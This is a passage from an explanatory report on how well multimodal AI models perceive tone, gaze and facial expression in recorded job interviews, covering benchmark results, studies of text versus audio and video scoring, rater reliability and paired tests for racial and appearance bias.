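Weaker models may fail because they don't encode the sound properly, or because they encode it but don't use it in their answers. Peng and colleagues examined two open models with probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal numbers. In Gemma-4 12B, a probe at an early layer identified the higher-pitched of two segments 97.9 per cent of the time. The model's own answers to the same question were right 49.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the probe was right 88.0 per cent of the time and the model's answers 54.3 per cent.

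A probe can pick up information that plays no part in the model's answers, so a high probe score does not show that the model uses that information. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) also altered the signal to see whether the answers changed. They tested four open models on recordings with the same or nearly the same words, so that only the delivery distinguished a question from a statement or one emotion from another.

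First they measured how much of the available information reached the answer. They compared the model's recall (the share of, say, real questions that it recognises as questions) under three conditions, and calculated

recovery = (audio − transcript) / (transcript with the tone written out − transcript).

A recovery of 100 per cent means that hearing the tone helps as much as reading a note that describes it. In telling questions from statements, three of the models recovered 30 to 36 per cent. The fourth, DeSTA2.5-Audio, recovered nothing because it labelled every clip a statement unless the text described the tone, even though a probe of its internal state could separate questions from statements perfectly.

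This kind of underuse was the main problem in 7 of 11 combinations of model and recording set. Phi-4-multimodal, by contrast, lost most of the emotional tone in its audio stage, before the language model could use it. Audio-Flamingo-3 recovered 92 per cent of the emotional information in one collection of recordings but only 43 per cent in another, so success on one set of voices is weak evidence of how a model will perform on another.

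The researchers then took the model's average internal state for one kind of clip, subtracted its average state for the opposite kind, and added the difference, d, to the state h just before the model answered:

h → h + αd

In every combination tested, this edit shifted the answers in the expected direction, so the signal can influence the model's output. For Qwen2.5-Omni on neutral and angry speech, recall of the angry clips rose from 37 to 100 per cent as the strength of the edit, α, increased to 2. But strong edits also cause some neutral clips to be labelled angry. They make the model more likely to answer "angry" without making it better at distinguishing angry speech from neutral speech. A hiring product adjusted in this way might rate every candidate as warmer without ranking them more accurately.

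Training works better. Peng and colleagues added small trainable modules to the layers where acoustic information tended to fade, and trained them on 103,878 questions with 219 hours of audio. On patterns within the recording, Gemma-4 12B's score rose from 35.4 to 66.2 per cent, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's rose from 34.0 to 78.4 per cent, slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Qwen's S rose from 1.8 to 38.9 points, so most of its improvement came from better use of the recording.

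The training questions used the same formats as the test questions, which may account for some of the improvement. The researchers also trained the models to leave their answers to 16,000 questions about content unchanged. Without this training, accuracy on questions about the words fell by 10.5 points in Gemma and 5.6 in Qwen. A vendor that tunes a model to recognize tone should check that it still interprets candidates' words accurately.

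Developers can therefore probably fix models' poor perception of tone, even in small open models. An argument against scoring tone that relies only on this flaw may not hold for long. The weak link between tone and job performance is a more lasting objection.

### Following the head instead of the eyes

To test gaze perception, Zhang and colleagues took 1,360 photos of a man at a table looking at one of two, three or four objects. The models had to identify the object. The human results come from a separate set of 900 photos that the researchers consider about equally hard.

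| | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| Gaze-LLE, a specialised gaze model | 78% | 67% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

GPT-5.2 scored 6 to 14 points above chance, while people scored 44 to 55 points above chance. In a preliminary round of 111 models, 94 showed no statistically significant improvement over chance.

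In photos where the man kept his head still and moved only his eyes, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B chose the object in front of his head more often than the one he was looking at, and the position of his eyes had no reliable effect on their answers. Newer models are not always better at this, since the older GPT-4o responded slightly to his eyes, although the direction of his head still affected its answers more.

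Gaze-LLE, a specialised program, made the same mistake. It got only 15.7 per cent of the conflicting photos right, well below chance, because the direction of the head systematically led it to the wrong object. After further training on photos from the experiment, it reached 34.2 per cent. The researchers think the most likely cause is the training data, since pictures from the internet seldom show eyes in detail and may include too few people whose head and eyes point in different directions. The study used only one man in the main set and two women in the pilot, so it cannot show how the error varies with eye shape, glasses or make-up.

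EyeVLM, a benchmark from Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes on VLM*, gives a more favourable picture. A model sees an ordinary scene and has to mark the point at which a particular person is looking. The researchers measure the angle between the marked direction and the correct one. On a sample of 1,000 test cases, the average errors were:

- 11.0° for the best specialised gaze model
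- 14.2° for Qwen3-VL-8B after training on gaze
- 16.4° for Gemini 3.1 Pro
- 22.4° for GPT-5.4 Thinking
- 29.9° for Qwen3-VL-8B without that training.

The general models came closer to the specialists when they only had to say whether two people were looking at each other. The researchers scored this with F1, which combines precision (how many of the reported cases are real) and recall (how many of the real cases the model reports):

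F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5.4 scored 0.88 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.85, compared with 0.90 for the specialised model. Posture and setting reveal a lot about whether two people are in conversation, so a model may need less precise information about the eyes. Detailed prompts with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning cut the untrained Qwen model's average error in locating the gaze target from 48.5° to 30.7°, but did not improve its judgments about who was looking at whom.

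The difference in the pictures helps explain why these results are so much better than the near-guesswork at the table. In everyday scenes, the head, body and activity usually point to the same place as the eyes, so a good score doesn't prove that a model is reading the eyes. Gaze-LLE has matched human accuracy on internet photos, according to Zhang and colleagues, but its accuracy fell to 47 per cent with four objects on a table.

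In *VL4Gaze*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) turned an existing collection of everyday photos into 489,000 questions and answers about gaze. They found that training Qwen3-VL-8B on them cut its error in judging gaze direction by 84 per cent. The same caution applies here, because the model may have become better at using the whole scene.

In job interviews, head and body position give models much less help, because almost every candidate sits facing a screen and these cues vary little from person to person. Any information in a candidate's gaze is therefore mainly in the eyes, which general models were worst at reading in the tabletop experiment.

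### Why eye contact does not survive a webcam

In a room, a candidate makes eye contact by looking at the interviewer's eyes. On a video call, a candidate who looks at the interviewer's face usually seems to be looking down in the recording, even if the eye tracking is perfect, because the camera tends to sit above the face on the screen.

The size of the error follows from simple geometry. If the face is a distance d from the lens and the candidate sits a distance D from the screen, the angle between them is

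θ = arctan(d / D).

If the interviewer's face is on screen 10 centimetres below the lens and the candidate sits 60 centimetres away, a candidate watching the interviewer looks about 9.5° below the lens. At 20 centimetres below the lens, the angle is about 18°. A candidate whose camera is on a laptop while the call is on a monitor to one side will appear to look away throughout, however attentive they are. To appear to make eye contact in the recording, the candidate has to look at the lens instead of at the interviewer.

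Collecting more video does not solve this. Suppose a system makes a random error of 16° in judging gaze in each frame, and averages 105 frames of an answer. If the errors were independent, the error in the average would shrink to 16 / √105, or about 1.6°. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the true gain would be smaller. The 9.5° error from the camera's position would be the same in every frame, so a longer recording would only increase the system's confidence in its mistaken estimate that the candidate was looking down.

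Software could measure the offset by asking each candidate to look at the lens and then at several points on the screen. This would correct for the camera's position as long as the candidate didn't move much or drag the video window elsewhere. It still couldn't distinguish looking at the interviewer from looking at notes next to the interviewer's face. In an asynchronous interview, the candidate may be rereading the question.

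Human raters watching the recording see the same lowered eyes. They tend to reward eye contact, so they may mark candidates down because of where the camera was, and a model trained on their ratings can learn to do the same.

### Naming expressions and finding muscle movements

Tests of facial expression come in two forms. In one, the model has to name the emotion that people assigned to a photo. In the other, it lists the facial muscle movements, called action units. The second is closer to pure perception, because whether a cheek is raised can be judged without knowing what the person feels.

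In *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on FERBench, a benchmark of 11,072 photos from four well-known collections. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the human label 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 to 14.3 per cent for guessing. Its scores for individual emotions ranged from 81.5 for happiness to 9.1 for contempt, with 59.7 for sadness and 42.5 for fear. Models do well on broad smiles and much worse on expressions that are subtle or rare in their training data.

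In FERBench, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each scored about 23 per cent overall, mostly because they answered "neutral" when a photo was blurred. GPT-4o scored 22.9 per cent on RAF-DB, one of the benchmark's four collections, but *Facial-R1* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reported 62.7 per cent for GPT-4o on the same collection. The 40-point gap is too large to put down to chance. It more likely comes from differences in the prompt, the model version or the handling of the images, which make the low OpenAI scores in FERBench unreliable. For employers, this means that a published score for a named model may not apply to the same model inside a hiring product.

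Specialised systems still lead on collections they have trained on, scoring about 93 per cent on RAF-DB. On AffectNet, a harder set of photos, the best reached only 68.6 per cent in the comparison by Wu and colleagues.

Results are similar for detecting facial muscle movements. On DISFA and BP4D, two standard collections of video coded for these movements, GPT-4o scored an F1 of 56.5 and 59.5 per cent, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without training for the task, scored 22.1 and 16.9. Facial-R1, a system built by training the same Qwen model, reached 73.1 and 67.4. Specialised detectors are not far ahead. *DIME* (2026) lists 69.4 per cent on BP4D for an established one. If precision and recall are both 60 per cent, which gives an F1 roughly equal to GPT-4o's, four in ten of the movements a system reports are not there, and it misses four in ten of the real ones.

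An average score can also hide poor detection of the movement that matters most. *ActFER* (2026) reports scores for each action unit. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, detected the pull of the lip corners in a smile with an F1 of 73.7 per cent, but scored only 3.1 per cent on raised cheeks. InternVL3.5-4B scored 67.6 and 2.1 per cent. Raised cheeks distinguish a Duchenne smile from other smiles, so these two models could detect a smile but could barely distinguish which kind it was.

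ActFER improves on this by letting the model zoom in. The system finds and aligns the face, chooses whether to enlarge the eyes or mouth, identifies the muscle movements and then names an emotion. Training rewards it for getting the movements right as well as the emotion, and for zooming only when that helps. Its score for detecting raised cheeks rose to 58.2 per cent. On FERBench it scored 73.9 per cent overall, about 12 points above Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a model small enough to run on modest hardware. This suggests that much of what general models miss is visible in the picture, and that a vendor willing to train its own system can recover some of it.

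Research on this is recent and limited. A June 2026 review, *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era*, found no study in its collection that reported how well a language-based model detects action units. The data also come from few people. DISFA contains tens of thousands of images of only 27 people, and BP4D includes only 41 people. Thousands of frames of one person's face provide little information about the next applicant's.

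### Errors by race, sex, age and skin tone

Datasets of 27 or 41 people are too small to estimate error rates for groups such as women over 50 with dark skin. Facial-R1 and ActFER report scores by dataset, emotion and muscle movement, but not by age, sex or skin color.

*From Bias to Balance* (2024) compared how well GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now old models, recognised emotions in photos of faces of different races. In one set of photos, GPT-4o mistook fear for surprise 2.46 times as often for Black women as for White women, and anger for disgust 2.1 times as often. The differences did not all disadvantage the same group. Recognition rates fell as low as 16.3 per cent for fear and 27.6 per cent for sadness, with particular trouble on Asian and White faces.

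A ratio such as 2.1 does not show how many people are affected. It could mean that a model confuses anger with disgust in 1 per cent of White women's photos and about 2 per cent of Black women's, or in 20 per cent and 42 per cent. An employer needs the rates as well as the ratio for the expressions that its own system scores. Racial categories are also a poor substitute for skin tone, which varies widely within each category and more directly affects how a camera records a face.

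Skin tone affects how models judge a person's character. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) tested several vision-language models with yes-or-no questions about the personalities of people in pictures, who differed in gender, race, age and skin tone. The models gave "yes" a higher than average probability on more than 80 per cent of the negative traits for people with the darkest skin tones, and on more than 65 per cent of the positive traits for people with two lighter tones. They also did so on more than 60 per cent of the negative traits for men, and their responses differed by age group.

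If an employer asks a multimodal model how "trustworthy" or "confident" a candidate seems, skin tone can affect the answer even when the model identifies every expression correctly, so better detection of muscle movements would not remove this bias. Asking about a visible movement leaves less room for such bias than asking about a trait, but error rates may still differ between groups.

### From short clips to real interviews

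The clips in LISTEN last 3.5 seconds on average. A typical answer in a HireVue interview lasts a minute and three-quarters, 30 times as long. Over that time a candidate may hesitate, warm up, laugh at a slip and finish firmly. A scoring system has to weigh and combine these moments, and a test on single clips doesn't measure how well it does that.

Test questions also make the job easier, because the right answer is always on the list and most of the clips and photos were chosen for their expressiveness. In an interview, a model must often first decide whether there is any expression worth noting. If it has to choose between happiness, anger and fear, it will find one of them in the face of someone who is only listening.

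The correct answer for an acted clip is the emotion the actor set out to perform, and for a photo from the internet it is the label that viewers agreed on. An interview has no comparable correct answer for confidence or enthusiasm. A model might do very well on acted speech, because actors make their emotions easy to hear, but detect little emotion in the restrained voice of an accountant describing a difficult audit.

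The tests could also understate models' abilities. Several minutes of one person's speech could let a model learn how that person normally sounds, which a short clip cannot. It is uncertain whether models would benefit, because ten-turn conversations helped them little in the experiment by Miller and colleagues.

Laboratory failures are a better guide to how a model will perform in interviews than laboratory successes. If a model cannot tell where someone is looking in a sharp photo, with a short list of possible answers, an employer has no reason to trust its account of eye contact in a compressed webcam recording. A model that passes the same test is worth testing on real interviews, but passing does not show that it will work there.

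## Studies that score recorded interviews with and without sound and picture

Sound and picture are worth scoring only if they add information that the transcript lacks. Researchers have tested this in several ways, which can give different results for the same interviews. Sound or picture may predict well alone but only repeat what the words convey, so the most informative tests add one of them to the transcript or remove one from a system that uses all three.

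### Early studies

In 2017, Chen, Zhao and colleagues analysed 1,891 recorded answers from 260 people hired through Amazon's online job marketplace (*Automated Video Interview Judgment on a Large-Sized Corpus Collected Online*). Participants had a minute to prepare and two minutes to answer each question about their past behaviour at work. Five experienced raters at ETS, an American testing organisation, judged the speakers' personalities and whether they would hire them for an entry-level office job.

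To treat words, sound and picture alike, the researchers turned sound and picture into a kind of text. Their software averaged the sound over each second and the picture over each half-second, sorted these averages into a few dozen types at most, and wrote each answer as a string of type numbers. A text classifier could then count a recurring facial movement as if it were a word. The classifier had to decide whether each answer belonged in the top or bottom half of the ratings, so guessing would give an F1 of about 0.50.

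For the hiring recommendation, the words alone reached an F1 of 0.66 and the sound alone 0.63. Combining them gave 0.65 or 0.63, depending on the technique. Sound therefore added nothing to the words, perhaps because fluent speakers also give better-organised answers. The picture did no better than chance. But the method was too crude to represent a voice that grew steadier during the answer, because it counted the types of moment without regard to their order.

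The gap was much wider for personality. Predictions from words scored between 0.78 and 0.86, while predictions from the picture beat chance on only three of the five traits, with a best score of 0.56, and those from sound never beat chance. This comparison may overstate how well words predict personality. The raters used different lists of adjectives for different types of question, and a text model can easily identify the question from the answer. If some adjectives drew higher ratings than others, identifying the question would have improved the model's predictions without any information about the candidate.

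Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (2022), built models that combined words, voice and nonverbal behaviour and tested them on three sets of mock interviews with 1,073 people in all. Models trained on interviewers' ratings of personality agreed with such ratings in the other sets, though the evidence on their reliability was mixed. Models trained on candidates' descriptions of themselves showed little reliability or validity.

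In a later study, *Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?*, Hickman, Tay and Woo (2025) trained models to predict cognitive ability and tested words, voice and nonverbal behaviour separately. Words predicted it best, and adding voice or nonverbal behaviour did not improve the predictions. The researchers concluded that only verbal behaviour should count in assessing cognitive ability. However, cognitive ability is the quality that people are most likely to reveal through what they say, so the result does not rule out that voice could help when an employer wants to know how someone will sound to customers.

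### AVI-Personality

*AVI-Personality* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, August 2026) makes the most direct recent comparison. In the study, 646 people in the United States applied for a fictitious management traineeship and recorded answers to six questions, producing 3,876 videos. They could not re-record their answers. Four of the questions each targeted one trait: honesty-humility (which covers sincerity, fairness and modesty), extraversion, agreeableness or conscientiousness. The extraversion question, for example, asked candidates how they usually behave when they join a new team.

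Twelve raters took nine hours of training, and at least three of them rated each candidate on a five-point scale with a description of the behaviour that earns each score. The researchers then trained models from earlier work on 452 people, used another 64 to tune them and tested them on the remaining 130. They measured mean squared error:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (predicted score − human score)²

| Input | Best model | Average MSE over four traits |
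|---|---|---|
| Words with sound, picture or both | HFUT-VisionXL | 0.123 |
| Words | PersonalityLLM | 0.125 |
| Picture | Swin Transformer | 0.161 |
| Sound | Whisper | 0.190 |

The square root of the MSE, which gives a typical error in points on the rating scale, is 0.354 for the best text model and 0.351 for the best multimodal one. The difference is too small to matter in practice, and with 130 people in the test it could easily be due to chance. Each best score is also partly luck, because the researchers tried eight text models and six multimodal ones.

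The ranking reverses when the best model is chosen for each trait separately, with the text models averaging an MSE of 0.098 and the multimodal models 0.117. Sound and picture look most useful for extraversion, where the best multimodal model has an MSE of 0.111 and the best text model 0.149. That fits what one would expect of a trait that people show in how they talk, but it is one result out of four.

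### What a model would score by ignoring the candidate

An MSE means little unless it is compared with the error from giving every candidate the same rating. If that rating is the average human score, the MSE equals the variance of the human scores, and a useful model has to do better. Zhang and colleagues do not report this variance, but two of their visual models, ViT-MAE and SigLIP2, have identical errors to three decimal places on all four traits, averaging 0.214. Different models that used the picture would almost never match so exactly. The most likely explanation is that both gave every candidate nearly the same score. This is an inference, as Zhang and colleagues do not discuss the matching errors.

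With 0.214 as a rough baseline, the share of the variation that a model explains is

1 − MSE / 0.214,

which comes to about 42 per cent for words, 43 per cent for the best multimodal model, 25 per cent for the picture and 11 per cent for sound.

The picture's 25 per cent is probably misleading. Hu and colleagues, who used the same interviews, report the same four errors for the Swin Transformer, but its correlations with the human ratings lie between −0.07 and 0.05. The model had essentially no ability to tell who would get a higher rating, so its low error must have come from predicting ratings close to the average.

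This also puts a limit on the baseline. For any set of predictions whose correlation with the human scores is r,

MSE ≥ (1 − r²) × variance of the human scores.

When the correlation (r) is close to zero, the variance can be no larger than the mean squared error (MSE), here 0.161. If the variance is 0.161, words explain only about 22 per cent of it, and the best sound model does worse than a constant prediction. The true figure remains uncertain. Hu and colleagues describe testing the Swin Transformer on about 80 per cent of the candidates, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested on 20 per cent, so it is odd that the errors agree at all. Researchers could remove the doubt by reporting a correlation and the error of a constant prediction beside every MSE.

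*Frozen Multimodal Embeddings for AI-Assisted Interview Assessment of Personality and Cognitive Ability* (Hung, Suen and colleagues, 2026) compares a multimodal system with a simple baseline other than a constant. The team entered a competition with the same six questions and 644 candidates, in which one task was to classify people's cognitive ability as low, medium or high. Their multimodal system was right for 53.1 per cent of the 64 people they checked it on. A small model that used only each person's gender, age, education and work experience was right for 57.8 per cent.

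The systems differed by only three people, so neither was clearly better. Faces and voices reveal age and gender, so a multimodal system could get some of its accuracy from those instead of from the answers, and its overall score would not show this. An employer buying such a system should ask how accurate it is compared with a model that has only background facts.

The same entry also shows that small samples can easily mislead. In the other task, predicting how candidates described their own personalities, the system's mean squared error was 0.270 on the 64 people whom the researchers had also used to choose and adjust it, but 0.343 in a stricter check without that adjustment. In that check, predictions of conscientiousness were most accurate with words alone, while predictions of the other three traits were most accurate with words plus one other channel.

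### Interviews in which sound and picture help more

The strongest evidence for the other channels comes from Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *RecruitView*. Their 2,011 clips show students at Manipal universities in India answering interview questions. Clinical psychologists did not give marks. They watched two answers to the same question and chose, for example, the person who seemed more confident. After about 27,000 such choices, a statistical model gave each clip a score θ on each of 12 qualities, so that

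P(clip A beats clip B) = e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB).

This prevents generous and harsh raters from using the scale differently. It does not remove a preference that the psychologists share.

The picture alone had an average rank correlation of 0.452 with these scores across the 12 qualities, compared with 0.425 for the words alone and 0.379 for the sound alone. The full system, which combines all three, reached 0.568.

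The choice of qualities explains at least part of this. One of the 12 is facial expression, which a system that cannot process faces will have difficulty predicting. Another is speaking skill, and the definition of confidence includes posture, eye contact and tone of voice. The clips also average only 30 seconds and 82 words, so a text model has little to analyze.

Facial expression may have influenced even the ratings that should depend on the words. The psychologists' scores for facial expression correlated 0.74 with their scores for the answer itself, which were defined to cover relevance, coherence and structure. Expressive people may give better answers, or a lively face may have made the same answer seem better. In the second case, the picture helps the model reproduce the psychologists' mistake. Gupta and colleagues say that using their data or model for employment screening would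 be misuse.

Results also depend on how a system combines the channels. When Gupta and colleagues simply joined the three sets of features together, the correlation was 0.444, slightly below that for the picture alone. The early finding that sound added nothing to words may also be due to a combining method that failed to use the information in the sound.

E-AVI, which Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, offers a second look at the same clips. They removed one channel at a time:

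| E-AVI's inputs | Rank correlation with the ratings | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Words, sound and picture | 0.541 | |
| Without picture | 0.490 | 0.051 |
| Without sound | 0.458 | 0.083 |
| Without words | 0.439 | 0.102 |

Removing the words lowers E-AVI's performance most, and removing the sound lowers it almost as much. Removing the picture has the smallest effect, although the picture was the best single channel for Gupta and colleagues. Both findings can hold if much of what the picture conveys is also present in the voice and words. The losses have no confidence intervals, and the test set contains only about 30 people, so the order of the channels could change with another sample.

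Sound and picture might contribute more if models perceived them better. When annotators audited E-AVI's written observations, they found full support for about nine in ten of those about the text but only about three in four of those about sound or picture. Most of the rest were partly right or overstated, but the recordings gave no support for 7.2 per cent of the observations about sound and 9.8 per cent of those about the picture. Wang and colleagues also inspected the 30 answers on which E-AVI did worst relative to a simpler trained model. The main problem was wrong observations in 17 answers, missing observations in 8 and the scoring stage in 5.

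### General-purpose models without training on ratings

Most of the results so far come from systems that learned from human ratings. Models given only instructions are far less predictable. On the RecruitView clips, GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL both had negative correlations, of −0.42 and −0.36. Adding three rated examples raised these only to −0.34 and −0.23. But on a second set of interviews, with 101 employees of three hotels in southern China, the same models had positive correlations of 0.33 and 0.19 without any examples.

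Wang and colleagues do not explain the negative correlations, which are too strong to be likely due to chance. A reversed scale would produce them, and the mistake would not show in the trained systems' results, because a system can learn a scale in either direction. But Gupta and colleagues checked some of the videos by eye and found that those with high scores did show clearer speech and more confidence. Perhaps the general models give high scores to a style of answer that the psychologists disliked, but nobody has tested this. The positive results are also uncertain, since the hotel test set contains only about ten people.

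An employer can guard against this cheaply by having people rate a sample of its own interviews before it uses a general-purpose model, and checking that the model's scores at least rise when the human ratings do.

Shan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found large errors when they tested models on the AVI-Personality interviews in *Cross-Protocol Personality Assessment with LLMs*. GPT-5 had an MSE of 0.646 when it worked from written descriptions of what candidates said, how they sounded and what the video showed. A model that processed the video directly had an MSE of 0.630, and one that processed the sound directly had 1.398. All three are several times the error from predicting the same score for every candidate, whichever baseline one uses.

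These figures can make a model look less useful for hiring than it is. A model that gave every candidate exactly 0.8 points too much would have an MSE of 0.64 and still rank everyone perfectly. But an employer still cannot assume such scores are accurate or reuse a pass mark set for human ratings. When Shan and colleagues gave three smaller language models five human-rated examples from a different set of interviews for each candidate, the MSE fell sharply to 0.228, still slightly above the rough baseline of 0.214.

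Instructions and set-up can matter as much as the choice of model. Shan and colleagues report an average MSE of 0.630 for Qwen2.5-VL on these interviews, while Hu and colleagues report 0.162 for the same model.

Hu and colleagues also found a case in which sound made the scoring worse. An audio model used to identify the emotion in candidates' voices labelled 30 per cent of the answers sad, 14 per cent contemptuous and 9 per cent bored, although the candidates were mostly neutral. Slow or low-pitched speech seems to have caused these errors. When the system then scored extraversion, its MSE was 0.29 for voices labelled "neutral", 0.66 for "sad" and 0.80 for "anxious". A candidate with a naturally low voice could get a lower extraversion score because the model mislabelled their emotion.

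Their complete system nevertheless seemed to benefit from every channel. On the AVI-Personality interviews, its MSE was 0.150 with all inputs, 0.217 without the picture, 0.296 without sound and 0.569 without words. This looks like much stronger evidence for sound and picture than the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, but the system was not trained on ratings, so removing an input may have made all its scores more generous or more severe. That would raise the MSE even if the ranking stayed the same. Correlations for each version would have shown whether the ranking changed.

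### The ceiling that unreliable ratings impose

Even a perfect model cannot agree perfectly with ratings that contain random error. Suppose that a rating y consists of a stable part t, which is the average that a very large panel of similar raters would give, plus the chance error of the few raters who actually watched. Reliability is the share of the variance in y that comes from t. A model's score x cannot predict the chance error, so

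corr(x, y) = corr(x, t) × √reliability.

The correlation with t cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation can never exceed √reliability.

In AVI-Personality, five professional recruiters also rated how well candidates would meet the requirements of the traineeship, with at least two recruiters for each candidate. The reliability of these ratings was 0.379 for absolute agreement, which counts a recruiter's general harshness as error, and 0.575 for consistency, which ignores it. These figures limit a model's expected correlation with the ratings to √0.379 ≈ 0.62 and √0.575 ≈ 0.76. The lower ceiling matters because different candidates had different recruiters, so a candidate rated by two harsh ones would get a lower label for the same interview unless the researchers corrected for it.

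Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether these reliabilities describe one recruiter's rating or the average of several. If they describe one recruiter, the average is more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings, each with reliability R:

k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R)

With two recruiters, the reliability estimates rise from 0.379 to 0.55 and from 0.575 to 0.73, which raises the ceilings on correlation to 0.74 and 0.85. A vendor's claim of a 0.80 correlation with ratings like these could be true only if the higher ceiling applies.

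The personality ratings were more reliable. For the four targeted questions, absolute agreement ranged from 0.65 for honesty-humility to 0.82 for extraversion, so a model's correlation with the ratings could reach at most about 0.81 and 0.90, respectively. In the HireVue study by Liff and colleagues, the human ratings had a reliability of 0.66, so the maximum correlation was 0.81. The models used only transcripts, and their correlation of 0.66 with those ratings was about four-fifths of that maximum. Adding voice and face could improve agreement with the raters somewhat, but not by much.

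Higher agreement with raters is not always an improvement, because the stable part t includes preferences that raters share, such as a liking for eye contact. A model given video of the candidate's eyes may therefore match the raters' scores more closely for reasons unrelated to the job.

The ceiling does not limit how useful a model can be, either, because a model learns from hundreds of ratings and much of the chance error in them cancels out. Hickman, Tay and Woo found that models trained on observers' ratings of intellect were more strongly related to outside criteria than the ratings were. However, the models were less good at distinguishing different qualities. Those for general mental ability, verbal ability and intellect all captured similar behaviour, so an employer given three separate scores would have learned less than it seemed.

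### Agreement with raters or performance in the job

Nearly all these studies measure how well a model predicts what people thought of a recording. They do not track candidates after hiring. The participants in AVI-Personality applied for a fictitious job, and those in the 2017 study were paid to complete an online task.

In AVI-Personality, the trained raters' personality scores explained 18 to 27 per cent of the variation in the recruiters' scores, while candidates' descriptions of their own personalities explained only 3 to 11 per cent. The researchers take this as evidence that the raters' scores are valid, but the raters and recruiters had watched the same videos. If a pleasant voice impressed everyone, the two sets of scores would correlate whether or not either was accurate.

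The recruiters' scores show signs of such a general impression. They scored integrity, collegiality, social versatility, willingness to develop and overall performance separately, but a statistical analysis found only one dimension behind all five. The four specific scores together explained 87 per cent of the variation in the overall score. The researchers read this as a common core of interview effectiveness, but it could equally mean that recruiters decided whether they liked a candidate and scored each quality to match. Candidates' self-ratings correlated only modestly with the trained raters' scores, from 0.22 for honesty-humility to 0.42 for extraversion on the targeted questions.

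A few studies use outcomes from outside the interview:

- The average correlation of 0.24 that Liff and colleagues (2024) found between HireVue's scores and job performance comes from transcripts alone, so it supports scoring the words and leaves open what sound or picture would add.
- Hickman, Bosch and colleagues found that their personality scores predicted academic outcomes. Their models did use voice and nonverbal behaviour, but success at university is not job performance, and a prediction from all three channels together does not show what each one contributed.
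- Chen and colleagues cite earlier research on a webcam test whose scores correlated 0.26 with success in job placement. That figure describes the test as a whole and does not separate the voice or face from the words.

Wang and colleagues had HR staff rate the hotel interviews but did not compare the scores with the employees' job performance. This was a missed opportunity, because all 101 participants already had jobs, and manner might matter in their work with guests.

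A proper test would first predict job performance from the transcript score and then check whether a score for voice or face improves the prediction. It needs many employees, because the likely improvement is small. Suppose, as in the earlier example of incremental validity, that the voice raised the correlation from 0.24 to 0.27. The share of performance that the scores explain would rise from 5.8 to 7.3 per cent, and a standard calculation gives the number of people needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level:

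n ≈ 7.85 × (1 − 0.27²) / (0.27² − 0.24²) ≈ 475

Liff and colleagues had an average of about 225 people per employer, so two or three employers with samples of that size would have to pool their data to run such a test. They would have performance records only for the people they hired, and they would need to check separately whether adding sound or picture widened the gaps between groups. Until someone runs the test, a vendor that scores tone, gaze or expression can show at best that its software agrees with people who watched the same video.

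## Experiments that test for bias by changing the candidate or the recording

Close agreement between a model and human raters does not show which parts of a recording affected the model's scores. To find out, a tester can keep a candidate's answer the same, change one feature, such as the name, and compare the two scores. Economists have long used such paired tests on human employers, sending out matching résumés under different names.

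### How a paired test works

Write f(x, a) for the score that answer x receives under name a. The effect of using name a instead of name b is the average, over many answers, of

f(x, a) − f(x, b).

Differences in ability cancel out because the tester compares each answer with itself.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models for bias using 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The models had to decide, "yes" or "no", whether to offer each candidate a telephone interview.

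GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, treated both candidates alike in 22,628 pairs. It advanced only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs with different decisions, checks whether chance could explain it:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

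A value of 3.84 would be enough for significance at the 5 per cent level.

The gap understates how often changing the name changed the decision, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-3.5-turbo's decision changed in 5.8 per cent of pairs. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the gap was 3.01 points in favour of Black names, but the decision changed in 15 per cent of pairs. Some of those changes probably reflect quirks of particular names rather than race. They are still a problem for the candidates concerned, so an employer should count them as well as measure the gap.

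A name in a transcript is easy to swap. It may suggest a person's age or social class as well as their group, but using many names for each group reduces that problem. Changing the voice is much harder because a new speaker changes the pitch, speed and fluency along with the accent, and the speech recognition may then produce a different transcript. A cloned voice can keep the words fixed, but it may sound less natural in some accents than in others.

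Editing a face to change its apparent race can also change its apparent age, attractiveness or expression. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) proposes changing only the face in a real photo, which at least keeps the clothes and background the same. In a test of gaze, if the editor points the eyes at the camera but leaves the head turned away, a model that infers gaze from the head may not change its score, even though it would give a higher score to a candidate who faced the camera.

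Testers can limit these problems by using many speakers or faces per group and by running the unaltered version through the same editing software. They can also ask people whether the two versions differ in anything besides the intended feature.

### Glasses, bookshelves and an interview in German

Journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting in Munich tested a video scorer in 2021. Its maker, the local start-up Retorio, sold software that rated candidates on five broad personality traits. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* summarises the results:

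- Glasses made a White actress seem less conscientious to the software, and a headscarf made her seem much less neurotic.
- Darkening a Black woman's video made her seem less agreeable and more neurotic.
- A bookshelf or a picture in the background made an Asian man seem much more conscientious and much less neurotic than a plain background did.
- Changes to the sound made little difference.

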